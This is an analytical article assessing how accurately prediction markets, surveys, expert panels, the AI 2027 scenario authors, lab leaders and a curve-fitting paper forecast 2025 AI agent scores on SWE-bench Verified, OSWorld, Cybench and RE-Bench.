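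A third version of the question, Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench assistance, by 2025?*, covered only the "assisted" category, in which the model receives the files it needs to edit. When the record was 4.8%, traders gave a 90% chance of reaching at least 20% and a 46% chance of reaching at least 40%. Finding the right file is a large part of an agent's job, so those odds are weak evidence about the unassisted score.

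### Forecasts of dates

A question about when a score will be reached ends when that happens, so forecasters can't copy the answer from a leaderboard just before the deadline, as they could with the closing medians for 2024. Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024) had a median of 2 August 2025, and the event came on 12 June. A copy of the page from February 2025 showed nine forecasters and a median of 29 July. That forecast was good, since it was off by about seven weeks and was made at least three and a half months ahead. The exact error depends on which results the resolver accepted, and a stricter resolver might have chosen a later date.

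The crowd's full distribution is less impressive. The final version placed a quarter of its probability before 19 March 2025, which had already passed, and about 5% before 14 August 2024, two days before the question opened. Some of the eleven forecasters had evidently not updated their curves for a long time. A few outdated forecasts can noticeably shift the median in a group this small, though they would matter little in a large crowd.

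Metaculus forecasters expected 75% slightly too late but 90% too early, because they didn't foresee how much progress would slow near the top of the scale. Their median date for 90% was originally September 2025. By that month, the median of 15 forecasters had moved to 7 January 2026, but a week before that date the best score was still 80.9%.

### How Metaculus reached 71% on OSWorld

Metaculus opened its copies of the survey questions in December 2024. In an early snapshot of AI Digest's questions there, SWE-bench Verified had four forecasters, with a median of 77.3%. OSWorld (median 52.3%), Cybench (62.3%) and RE-Bench (1.01) had three forecasters each. The snapshot is undated but probably predates the o3 announcement on 20 December 2024, because its median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 14%, well below the roughly 25% that OpenAI reported for o3 that day.

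Those numbers were unstable within a single week, when the median forecast moved by 13.2 points for OSWorld, 12 for SWE-bench Verified and nearly 10 for Cybench. Each median came from only three or four people, so one new forecaster could shift it that much. None of these figures represents the view of Metaculus forecasters as a whole, although the site displays them in the same format as forecasts by hundreds of people.

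The later OSWorld forecasts were much steadier:

| Forecast | Date | People | Median | Middle 50% of probability | Median minus result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | probably December 2024 | 3 | 52.3% | n/a | −20.3 points |
| AI Digest survey | closed 20 January 2025 | 352 | 60% | n/a | −12.6 points |
| Metaculus | 22 February 2025 | 10 | 70.8% | 62.3–80.1% | −1.8 points |
| Metaculus | mid-June 2025 | 11 | 72.3% | 62.9–82.3% | −0.3 points |
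| Metaculus | last estimate | 12 | 71.9% | n/a | −0.7 points |

Almost all the improvement had happened by 22 February, when Metaculus showed 70.8%. In June, Metaculus had one more forecaster and a median 1.5 points higher, and its last estimate was 71.9%. Forecasters could not have reached the February figure just by following the leaderboard, because the record then was far below 70%. The February forecast was therefore much more informative than the closing medians for 2024. It implied a rise of about 46 points from the survey's starting score of 24.5%, and the actual rise was 48.

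The number of forecasters grew from three to ten over the same period, which could alone explain the change from 52% to 71%, so the change does not necessarily show that people learned from events. If the original three had all stayed near 52% and the seven newcomers had all said 71%, the median of the ten would be 71%, although nobody had changed their mind. The newcomers did have extra information, because they could take account of o3 and of Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in January 2025 to use a web browser on a person's behalf.

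The comparison is somewhat unfair to the survey's respondents, who had less of that information because the survey closed on 20 January, before Operator's release. Still, many of them answered after o3 was announced, and a month of news seems a weak explanation for an 11-point difference in the medians. It is at least as likely that the ten people on Metaculus happened to be more optimistic about computer use. One question and ten forecasters are too few to separate good judgement from luck.

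On Cybench, the three early forecasters predicted 62.3% and the survey's median was 62%, both about 20 percentage points below the result of 82%. On RE-Bench, the forecasters predicted 1.01, which was a little further from the recorded 1.13 than the survey's 1.1.

### What Manifold's traders were betting on

Manifold ran OSWorld as a market with seven score ranges. Traders spent money on the ranges they thought were too cheap, so the prices work as probabilities. A version for sweepstakes money, which users could cash out, closed early when the site ended its sweepstakes programme. On 12 February 2025, Manifold settled it at these prices:

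| Score range | Probability |
|---|---|
| 24.5–40% | 5% |
| 40–50% | 9% |
| 50–60% | 11% |
| 60–70% | 18% |
| 70–80% | 21% |
| 80–90% | 24% |
| 90–100% | 13% |

Traders considered 80–90% the most likely range, but the result fell outside it. Assuming an even spread within each range, the median forecast was about 74%, very close to both the result and the Metaculus forecast from ten days later. The agreement is encouraging, but only nine people had traded, and some of them may also have been reading or forecasting on Metaculus.

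Although the median was accurate, the prices show how unsure the traders were. On the same assumption, their 80% interval ran from roughly 46% to 92%. A company planning for 2025 would have learned that computer-use agents would probably improve a great deal, but little about whether they would end the year completing half of the tasks or nine-tenths of them.

The play-money version of the market stayed open. When Manifold resolved it on 17 January 2026, it had 34 traders and gave an 83% chance to the 70–80% range, 7% to 60–70% and 4% to 80–90%. The deadline had passed more than two weeks earlier, so the remaining 17% of doubt had little to do with AI progress. Traders were mostly unsure which number AI Digest would announce, because the rules made AI Digest the source.

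The traders had good reason to worry. In the summer of 2025, OSWorld's maintainers replaced the original benchmark with a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. One commenter on the market compared scores on the two:

- Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 26–28% on the original to about 36% on the corrected version.
- OpenAI's computer-using agent had scored 32.6% on the original with 50 steps and 36% with 100 steps, but got about 31% on the corrected version with either limit.

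The new version could raise one agent's score by eight points or more and lower another's by up to five. A trader argued that the new scores shouldn't count because they didn't measure the same thing. Lifland replied that the question should be resolved using the best estimate of the score on the original benchmark, or cancelled. By the end, at least one trader with a large position had concluded that the new version counted.

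Traders also debated whether a top-scoring system had broken the rule against multiple attempts by exploring ten branches while working on a task. The trader who looked into it argued that this wasn't pass@10, because the system had to choose between the branches and couldn't consult the scoring program. He pointed out that a person can also think through several approaches before acting. His argument seems right under AI Digest's rules, which target attempts that the grader selects. The case does show how much of the final score can come from computation spent on a single task.

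These decisions affect how accurate every OSWorld forecast appears. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* first reported a score of 66.3%, which was corrected after the year had ended. With the uncorrected score, the 60–70% range would have won on Manifold, and the last Metaculus estimate would have been 5.6 points too high instead of 0.7 too low. The Metaculus group would still have been closer than the survey's median, but only by about 0.7 of a point instead of by a wide margin.

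### Small groups disagreed about SWE-bench Verified

The SWE-bench Verified forecasts are a useful check on the OSWorld success because several groups answered nearly the same question. Between 9 and 17 February 2025, ten people answered it in a private exercise that the Harvard student team ran on Metaculus. Their median forecast was 94.2%, with the middle half of their probability between 90.5% and 96.9%. The result was 80.9%.

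That 13.3-point error is larger than it looks, because the group expected agents to fail on about 6% of the problems and they failed on 19%. In log-odds, the forecast was 1.34 too high, a larger error than the survey's on any of its agent benchmarks. If 5 to 10% of the problems contain errors, as Epoch AI estimates, the forecast of 94.2% was also about the highest score an agent could get without cheating.

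The public copy of the question on Metaculus started at 77.3%, with four people forecasting, and its last estimate was 81.8%, less than a point from the result. That last estimate may have come late in the year, when the answer was easier to see. But the early estimate was only 3.6 points too low, closer than the Harvard group's forecast and the survey's 88%. The smallest group did best on this question, though a different group of four on Metaculus could easily have done worst.

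The o3 announcement may explain the Harvard group's optimism, but progress on the public leaderboard had already stalled when the group answered. The top score on the leaderboard had jumped from 54.2% to 62.2% in December 2024. One commenter on Manifold observed that it then rose by only a couple of points in the first half of January and not at all for over 30 days after that. Another later counted a gain of 2.4 points in three months. Both comments were accurate, but the slow pace did not continue, and the top score rose by more than 15 points over the rest of the year.

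In October 2025, with less than three months to go, two Manifold markets still gave different forecasts. Traders in the market that followed AI Digest gave a 59% chance to a score of 75–85% and about 36% to anything higher. The other market gave a 54% chance to 85–95% and only 37% to 70–84%. Its rules were somewhat different, as it relied on official announcements by developers, had no limit on computing costs and excluded ensembles of different approaches. These differences might justify a small gap, but hardly one of 18 points or more in the chance of exceeding 85%. If the markets had been busy, traders would have profited by betting on both until the prices agreed. Prices in thinly traded markets can stay inconsistent for a long time, so it makes little sense to quote either one as the market forecast.

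Some Metaculus questions about agents attract more forecasters, though still not many. In September 2025, 40 people were forecasting when an AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench with a time budget of 8 to 32 hours. Their median forecast was December 2027, and the question remains open.

### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, for a tournament held from June to October 2022. Participants earned rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the near-term questions had results by mid-2025, and that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall.

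The tournament is useful background but weak evidence about agent benchmarks. Its 38 questions covered several fields, so the groups could have been equally accurate overall even if one did better on AI and worse elsewhere. Its AI tests also predate modern agents. They measured how well a model answered questions, and a model can do that very well but still be unreliable over a hundred steps in a web browser.

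The Forecasting Research Institute is currently running the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects new forecasts every month over three years. The institute recruited over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. By repeating questions, it can see whether people change their views when results come in, which it couldn't learn from a one-off survey.

Some of LEAP's questions are about broad scenarios, which makes the forecasts harder to interpret. A reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected to the statement that experts gave a 28% chance to slow progress. Panelists had estimated the chance that the slow scenario would match reality better than the other scenarios offered, which is a weaker claim than saying it would come true. The institute agreed to correct the wording. Benchmark questions avoid this particular difficulty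 because the outcome is a number.

The clearest benchmark forecast appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), which covers the panel's fourth round. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of programming-contest problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 33% on one of the benchmark's problem sets. The institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

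If that score counts, the forecast was already 19 points too low before the forecast year began. The error is about 1.1 in log-odds, slightly larger than the survey's error on Cybench. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Hits 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro*, a news item about the institute's chart, describes the score as five years early, because the experts' forecasts didn't reach 33% until 2030. That description relies on only one score and on a forecast path several years long.

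The score comes from one problem set, which may contain few hard problems. Suppose it had only 15, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time. Chance in the choice of problems is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it could explain part of it. Testing many models on several sets and reporting the best result also makes a high score more likely. A newer set might be harder, so the 33% doesn't determine the best score for 2026.

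LiveCodeBench Pro is a coding test, but it isn't an agent benchmark in the sense that SWE-bench is. The model reads a self-contained problem and writes a program, which is checked against hidden test cases. The model doesn't need to explore an unfamiliar code base, choose between tools or recover from its own earlier mistakes. The experts' low forecast is evidence that they underestimated AI's skill at difficult programming problems. They might have underestimated agents as well, but an error on one kind of coding test doesn't reliably indicate the error on another. The survey's respondents, for example, were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified and too pessimistic about Cybench in the same year. The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons are more direct evidence of what experts expected from agents.

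## How did the AI 2027 authors and laboratory leaders do?

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project on 3 April 2025, is a scenario that describes, period by period, how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. Its benchmark predictions were much too high on SWE-bench Verified, came true about a month late on OSWorld, and were almost exact on Cybench. In February 2026 the authors estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they have since raised that figure. Laboratory leaders made bolder claims, but few of those can be checked against a number.

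### What the scenario predicted

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean made the forecasts in AI 2027, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote them as a story. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a series of agents that speed up its AI research, until the agents surpass humans at every task in 2027. For 2025 and 2026, the authors mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. They describe this part as much better grounded than the forecasts for later years.

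AI 2027 forecast in its footnotes that agents in "mid 2025" would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld. It put OpenAI's Operator at 38% on OSWorld and a typical skilled person at 70%. A third footnote, in the text that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, forecast that agents in "early 2026" would score 80% on OSWorld, 85% on Cybench and 1.3 on RE-Bench. It equated the RE-Bench score with the performance of top human experts given eight hours.

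*Security Forecast*, a supplement by Dean (2025), projects that OpenBrain's best internal model scores 40% on Cybench in December 2024, 80% in December 2025 and 100% in December 2026. The model is allowed up to ten attempts per task, at no more than the cost of human labour.

One of the authors later explained that each number refers to the end of its period. "Mid 2025" therefore means the end of August, and by the same logic "early 2026" means the end of April. That gives these due dates:

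| Benchmark | Due | Predicted | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OSWorld | August 2025 | 65% | 45.2% in mid-July, about 61% on 29 September |
| Cybench | December 2025 | 80% | 82% |
| OSWorld | April 2026 | 80% | 72.6% at the end of 2025 |
| Cybench | April 2026 | 85% | 82% at the end of 2025 |
| RE-Bench | April 2026 | 1.3 | 1.13 at the end of 2025 |

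AI 2027 forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, which was 10.5 points too high, or 0.66 in log-odds. The survey's error was slightly smaller, at 0.55, even though its respondents were forecasting almost a year ahead and AI 2027 less than five months. The record was still only 80.9% at the end of December.

Dean's Cybench forecast was only 2 points too low, with a gain ratio of 1.05. The survey he had helped run missed the same result by 20 points, though he had a few more months of news than its respondents. His forecast was for the best model inside a company, which he expected to be ahead of any public model, but the 82% result came from a model Anthropic had released. If a stronger unreleased model existed at the time, his forecast was off by somewhat more than 2 points.

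The April 2026 forecasts were not yet due when the authors did their grading in February, but the results at the end of 2025 show whether agents were on course. The end of December is halfway between the two OSWorld dates, so a steady rise from 65% to 80% would have reached 72.5% by then. The recorded score was 72.6%. On RE-Bench, a steady rise from 0.6 at the end of 2024 to 1.3 in April 2026 would have reached about 1.13 by the end of 2025, which is also the recorded score. The data are less precise than these matches suggest, because the RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks and the OSWorld maintainers had revised their benchmark in the meantime. Still, SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the four benchmarks on which agents were clearly behind the scenario at the end of the year.

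Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that agents solved 93% of cybersecurity problems, up from 15% in 2024. If those are Cybench scores, agents have already passed the 85% in the AI 2027 scenario.

AI 2027 generally predicted fast progress. As a result, it avoided the survey's two large underestimates, on computer use and hacking, but repeated the survey's overestimate on the widely watched coding test.

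### The authors' own grade

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's detailed trajectory with events, then stretches or shrinks the rest of the trajectory to match. It estimates a pace multiplier for each quantity. A multiplier of 0.5 means that reality is moving half as fast as the scenario.

OpenAI's valuation rose at roughly a third of the pace AI 2027 predicted. It was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI took about six months, reaching that figure by October. For SWE-bench Verified, the authors took 72% as the starting score and 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as the best result by mid-2025. If the predicted rise was steady, agents gained 2.5 of the expected 13 points, for a pace multiplier of about 0.19.

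There were 15 such predictions, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven of them were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. If those seven averaged 100%, the other eight must have averaged only about 53%. The authors therefore averaged within each category first and then across the categories, so that computing power counted once instead of seven times. This gave results between 58% and 66%, which they summarise as roughly 65%.

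Their reason is that they are fairly sure how much computing power companies will have, but much less sure what AI will be able to do with it. Checking a prediction about computing power therefore gives them little evidence about whether their view of AI progress is right. That seems a good reason, but it also means the headline number depends on a judgment, because the data don't settle whether 65% or 75% is the right answer.

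The 65% also covers more than the benchmark forecasts. It combines them with money, computing power and AI's effect on research speed, and the summary of the grading discusses SWE-bench Verified but not OSWorld or Cybench. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Time horizons were either on schedule or growing at about two-thirds of the predicted pace, depending on which of the authors' two curves one uses.

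The weakest category was "uplift", or how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the authors explained that the 17% figure for uplift mostly reflects a changed opinion about its level, not its growth rate. They now think AI helped researchers less in early 2025 than they believed at the time. Comparing a revised estimate for the present with an unrevised estimate for the past makes progress look slower than it was. The evidence is also thin. In a randomised trial METR ran with early-2025 tools, experienced open-source developers took longer when they could use AI, while Anthropic's technical staff later reported a median speed-up of 2x for coding. We can't tell from these results how uplift changed over the year, because the trial measured the effect of older tools while Anthropic's staff gave their opinions about newer ones.

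The authors used their 65% figure to revise the dates of the scenario's takeoff, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence. It would move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029, or to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 once they also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff.

The AI Futures Project has since revised its grade upward. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, put the pace of progress at about 70–90% of the scenario's. According to Second Thoughts, revenue had moved further ahead of the predictions and valuations had caught up, which may explain part of the change. The SWE-bench forecast was still wrong, because the score was ten points below it on the forecast date.

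The authors' timelines also changed, lengthening over 2025 and then shortening by April 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI so good that a company would rather lose its software engineers than lose the AI. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published another update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction but puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. These new forecasts are not evidence that the old ones were right.

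### Why outside graders disagreed

Readers had started grading the scenario long before its authors did. In mid-July 2025, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) compared the scenario's two mid-2025 predictions with the best scores at the time. Agents had gone from 38.1% to 45.2% on OSWorld, 20 points below the prediction, and from about 65% to 75% on SWE-bench Verified, 10 points below. The post suggested that both milestones might take six months instead of three. If the whole scenario slowed by the same factor, self-improving AI would arrive in 2029.

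In October, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded nearly the opposite, that the predictions were late "by weeks, not months". Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, with reported scores of 82% on SWE-bench Verified and about 61% on the revised OSWorld. A few days later, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 70% on the revised OSWorld. A critic in the comments thought much the same scores suggested "ai-2029 or even later".

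Some of the disagreement comes from the ten weeks between the posts. Most of it comes from three choices that the footnotes left open.

In its footnote, AI 2027 doesn't state what it took the SWE-bench record to be in April 2025. The public leaderboard showed scores between 62% and 65%, with one attempt per problem. Anthropic had also reported 70.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which generated several solutions in parallel, from which a scoring model selected one. A forecast of 85% implies a rise of 20 to 23 points from the leaderboard scores, but 14.7 points from Anthropic's.

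**Parallel attempts.** The same distinction applies to the result. With one attempt, the best score by the end of August was about 75%. With parallel attempts, Claude Sonnet 4 had reached 80.2% before the July post appeared, and the 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from parallel attempts too. How much of the predicted rise took place therefore depends heavily on which numbers go into the sum:

| Starting score | Score reached | Gain ratio |
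|---|---|---|
| 65%, one attempt | 74.5%, one attempt, August | 0.48 |
| 72%, the authors' figure | 74.5%, one attempt, August | 0.19 |
| 70.3%, parallel attempts | 80.2%, parallel attempts, August | 0.67 |
| 70.3%, parallel attempts | 82%, parallel attempts, 29 September | 0.80 |

It is safest to measure the starting and later scores in the same way. On that basis, agents made between half and two-thirds of the predicted progress by the end of August, so the authors' own figures look too harsh. Their starting score of 72% matches the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3, but AI Digest had excluded that score because it was the best of five attempts. If the authors used it, they compared a starting score from several attempts with a later result from one.

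According to the October post, parallel attempts should count because benchmarks measure capability and not cost, and because no amount of money would have bought these scores before 2025. The critic replied that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many attempts the method used, and that its scoring model might work only on the kind of code found in SWE-bench. Both arguments have some merit. The method isn't pass@k, because it picks its own answer, like the branching system that Manifold's traders argued about. But the forecast was about "agents" and set no limit on computing, so it can't be held to a rule for or against parallel attempts after the fact. The authors could have avoided the dispute by stating in the forecast whether such attempts counted.

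The July post treated the middle of July as a fair time to check the forecast for "mid 2025". The co-author replied that he had meant the end of August, but admitted that he had never made this clear and called the other reading natural. Because the forecast covered only a few months, the difference changes the verdict a great deal. The near miss came on 29 September, about six months after publication. That is 20% longer than predicted if the forecast was due on 31 August, and twice as long if it was due on 1 July.

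A fourth complication for OSWorld is that the prediction was about the original benchmark, while the autumn scores are from its revised version. The critic estimated that the best score on the original was nearer 56%, then partly withdrew the point because OpenAI's agent had scored lower on the revised version. On the most generous reading, agents reached 65% five weeks late. The July assessment, which put agents 20 points behind, was out of date within three months.

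The sceptics have the better case on SWE-bench Verified. The October post was right that 82% was close to the 85% target, but the parallel-attempt record had risen by only 1.8 points in the four months after May. At that rate, agents would have needed almost seven more months to reach the target. The forecast had been reasonable in April, though. Anthropic's Sonnet models scored 33.4%, 49.0%, 62.3% and 72.7% with single attempts between June 2024 and May 2025, a gain of about 3.5 points a month. One commenter extended that trend and got 83% for the end of August.

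A few other people had forecast these scores, although the October post said that nobody had and that there was therefore nothing to compare the predictions with. The small Metaculus group expected the first 75% score on SWE-bench Verified around the end of July, and AI 2027 expected 85% only a month later. The Metaculus forecast was much closer to the result.

### Was the scenario its authors' best guess?

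A common defence of AI 2027 is that its authors never expected progress to be as fast as the scenario describes. When it came out, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described it as something like an "80th percentile fast scenario", and a co-author repeated in the October discussion that it was faster than the team's median. By July 2025 the authors' medians for the arrival of very advanced AI ranged from about 2028 to 2033. The scenario's phrase "roughly our median guess" refers only to how quickly AI goes from research engineer to superhuman once 2027 begins, not to when that year's events are most likely to happen.

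The same co-author said the scenario was close to most of the team's *modes*, the year each member thought most likely for the arrival of an AI that outperforms the best human coders. A mode can come well before a median. If 2027 is the most likely single year at 20%, but the chances for later years add up to 65%, the mode is 2027 and the median is later.

Commenters pointed out another problem with building a story from the most likely event at each step. A step that should take six months can't finish more than six months early, but it can easily run two years late. A story in which every step takes its most likely time will therefore usually be too fast overall, even if each step is reasonable. One commenter compared this to an image in which each pixel has a 51% chance of being black. The single most likely image is solid black, but almost every image this process produces is close to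 half white.

The co-author answered that the team hadn't strictly followed such a procedure. They had also judged whether the whole trajectory looked plausible, because a story without surprises would be unrealistic.

This defence works fairly well for the overall pace. If the authors really thought there was only about a one-in-five chance of events moving as fast as in the scenario, they should have expected a multiplier below 1, and 65% or 80% does not reflect badly on them. The defence is weaker for the benchmark footnotes, which use the words "we forecast", concern events only a few months ahead, and come from the part of the scenario that the authors considered best grounded. Expecting superhuman coders in 2029 instead of 2027 should hardly have changed a forecast for August 2025.

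The defence also doesn't fit the pattern of the errors. A scenario that was too fast on every benchmark should have been too fast on Cybench, but Dean's number for December 2025 was slightly too low. The authors also lengthened their timelines during 2025, which they would have had little reason to do if that year's pace had matched their private expectations.

### Predictions by laboratory leaders

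AI company leaders know about unreleased models, which might help them forecast agents well, but this is hard to test with their public predictions. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* collects dozens of dated statements, but those by laboratory leaders are mostly about jobs, code or intelligence in general, and none gives a score on an agent benchmark.

The best-known exception to the vagueness is a prediction by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who said in early 2025, "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code." The six months ended in September 2025. Taylor graded the prediction false "in the relevant sense" and added that the number of lines is not a relevant metric.

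The qualification matters more than the grade because Amodei's sentence doesn't specify whose code counts, or whether code still counts after an engineer rewrites half of it. One company could pass 90% while most of the world's programmers were far below it, and each side could claim to have been right. AI Digest needed several paragraphs of rules to make a question about 500 fixed coding problems answerable, and people still argued about it. If AI does come to write 90% of the code by some agreed measure, the prediction will still have been wrong about the date.

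Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Taylor calls this mostly false, with the caveat that AI's very uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate. Other predictions were for 2026:

- Mark Zuckerberg guessed in 2025 that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's own AI efforts, not counting autocomplete. This is narrower than Amodei's claim and easier to settle, although only Meta has the data.
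- Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, expected systems that can act over "infinitely long time horizons" by the end of the year. No test of finite length could confirm that.

The predictions about 2025 that Taylor evaluated mostly overestimated progress. She warns that this is partly a selection effect, since people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot. By contrast, the sceptic Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of 2025. Her sample shows that specific, public and checkable forecasts came almost entirely from outsiders, even though insiders had better information, but it can't show that company leaders are worse forecasters than anyone else.

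In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* describes Anthropic as the only AI company its author knows of with an official timeline. Anthropic's definition of powerful AI includes matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, using every interface available to a person doing digital work, and working alone on complex tasks for hours, days or weeks. Redwood Research restated the prediction in more testable terms and was sceptical that it would come true by the early 2027 deadline.

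## Did statistical extrapolation beat human judgement?

In February 2025, a month after AI Digest's survey closed, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) predicted agent scores by fitting curves to past results. It covered all of the survey's four agent benchmarks except OSWorld. Its forecasts for January 2026 were slightly closer to the actual scores than the survey's medians on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but much further off on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench comparison is unfair to the paper, though, and its lead on the other two benchmarks is too small to show that curve fitting works better than judgement.

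### From release date to score

The forecast takes two steps, and the first uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and pick the one they prefer. The site turns these votes into Elo ratings, like those of chess players. A lead of 100 points means that the higher-rated model should win about 64% of comparisons. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that the best available rating rises in a straight line:

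Elo = a·t + b

Here t is a model's release date, a is the number of points gained per unit of time, and b sets the starting level. The second step turns a rating into a benchmark score with an S-curve:

score = L · σ(c·Elo + d), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

L is the curve's upper limit, c sets how steeply it climbs, and d sets where the climb begins. Suppose a model rated 1300 scores 50% on a test with L = 1, and every 100 extra Elo points add 1.5 to the log-odds. A model rated 1400 would then score 82%, and one rated 1500 would score 95%. If the best rating rises by 100 points a year, those are the forecasts for one and two years ahead.

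Substituting the first formula into the second gives L · σ(ca·t + cb + d), which is an S-curve in the release date, so using Elo as an intermediate step doesn't change the shape of the forecast. It does allow the forecast to use more data. A curve fitted directly to record scores can use only the few models that set records. The two-step method can also use weaker models to estimate which score goes with which rating, and leading models that nobody ran on the benchmark to estimate how fast ratings rise.

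Pimpale and colleagues assumed a ceiling L of 1 for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and of 1.67 for RE-Bench, where scores can exceed 1. A ceiling of 0.9 would have been defensible for SWE-bench Verified in early 2025, because some of the problems are faulty. That ceiling would probably have lowered the forecast for January 2026 and brought it closer to the result, but it would also have ruled out the scores above 90% that followed within months.

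### How well the method did on old data

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of predicting a benchmark score. Two predicted it directly from either the model's release date or the computing power used to train it. The other four used one of those inputs to predict either Elo or "PC-1", a single number that summarises a model's results across several tests, and then predicted the benchmark score from that.

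They compared the routes by backtesting, which means using earlier data to forecast results that are already known. The data covered 38 language models and six tests from a public leaderboard. The route from release date through Elo had an average error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for release date alone and 8.2 for the best of the six routes. They chose Elo partly because anyone can look up a leading model's release date and rating, while its training compute is often secret.

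The backtest supports the method only modestly. The six tests measure how well a model answers questions or follows instructions, and none involves an agent working through many steps. The backtest also predicted only a short way ahead, while the real forecast had to cover most of a year. A straight line can fit well for a few months and then become badly wrong. With only 38 models, a gap of about one percentage point between two routes could easily be due to chance, although the three-point advantage over date alone is somewhat more convincing.

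### Two forecasts for two kinds of scaffold

Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. For the low-elicitation SWE-bench Verified forecast, they ran 17 models through their simple scaffold, which had three tools and a 50-message limit. For high elicitation, they used the best publicly reported scores. They made only a low-elicitation forecast for RE-Bench because the available scores came from METR, which acknowledged putting little effort into elicitation.

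The two forecasts for January 2026 were 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and 55% and 66% on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues thought the gap was smaller on Cybench because few people had yet tried to optimise agents for it. The "high" Cybench forecast therefore reflected much less tuning than the "high" SWE-bench one.

| Forecast for January 2026 | Forecast | Result | Forecast minus result | Log-odds error |
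|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high elicitation | 87% | 80.9% | +6.1 points | +0.46 |
| SWE-bench Verified, low elicitation | 54% | 76.8% | −22.8 points | −1.04 |
| Cybench, high elicitation | 66% | 82% | −16 points | −0.85 |
| RE-Bench, low elicitation | 0.73 | 1.13 | −0.40 | −0.99 |

Measured in log-odds, three of the four forecasts were too low by similar and rather large amounts, and one was moderately too high. The RE-Bench log-odds figure uses the forecasters' ceiling of 1.67. The two high-elicitation forecasts missed by 11 points on average, close to the 9.5 points in the backtest.

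The survey's median forecasts were 88% on SWE-bench Verified and 62% on Cybench, which missed the results by 7.1 and 20 points. The curve was one point closer on SWE-bench Verified, but that difference is meaningless because repeated runs of an unchanged agent can differ by several points. It was four points closer on Cybench, which amounts to fewer than two of the 40 tasks. Both forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench.

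Epoch AI read the survey respondents' explanations and suspected that their Cybench forecasts were low partly because they hadn't extrapolated the existing trend. Pimpale and colleagues did extrapolate it and still forecast only 66%, so following their curve would have removed just a fifth of the survey's error. Dean did much better with a forecast of 80%, but judging human forecasters by the best of them, chosen after the result was known, would be unfair.

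### Why the RE-Bench comparison is unfair

The survey asked for the best score under rules that allowed many attempts, while Pimpale and colleagues extrapolated scores from lightly tuned agents. The recorded result fits the survey's question much better. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tested its model. The agent had 16 attempts at each task, with two hours per attempt, for a total of 32 hours. On most tasks the best attempt counted. (On one task the agent couldn't see its own score and so couldn't pick its best attempt, and Google used the average instead.)

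Taking the best of 16 attempts can raise a score a lot. For example, if an agent's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.3, its best of 16 would average about 1.13. These numbers are invented, and METR's scores may also have allowed some selection, so we can't conclude that the difference in how attempts were counted explains the whole 0.40 error. But the error can't be attributed entirely to the forecasting curve either.

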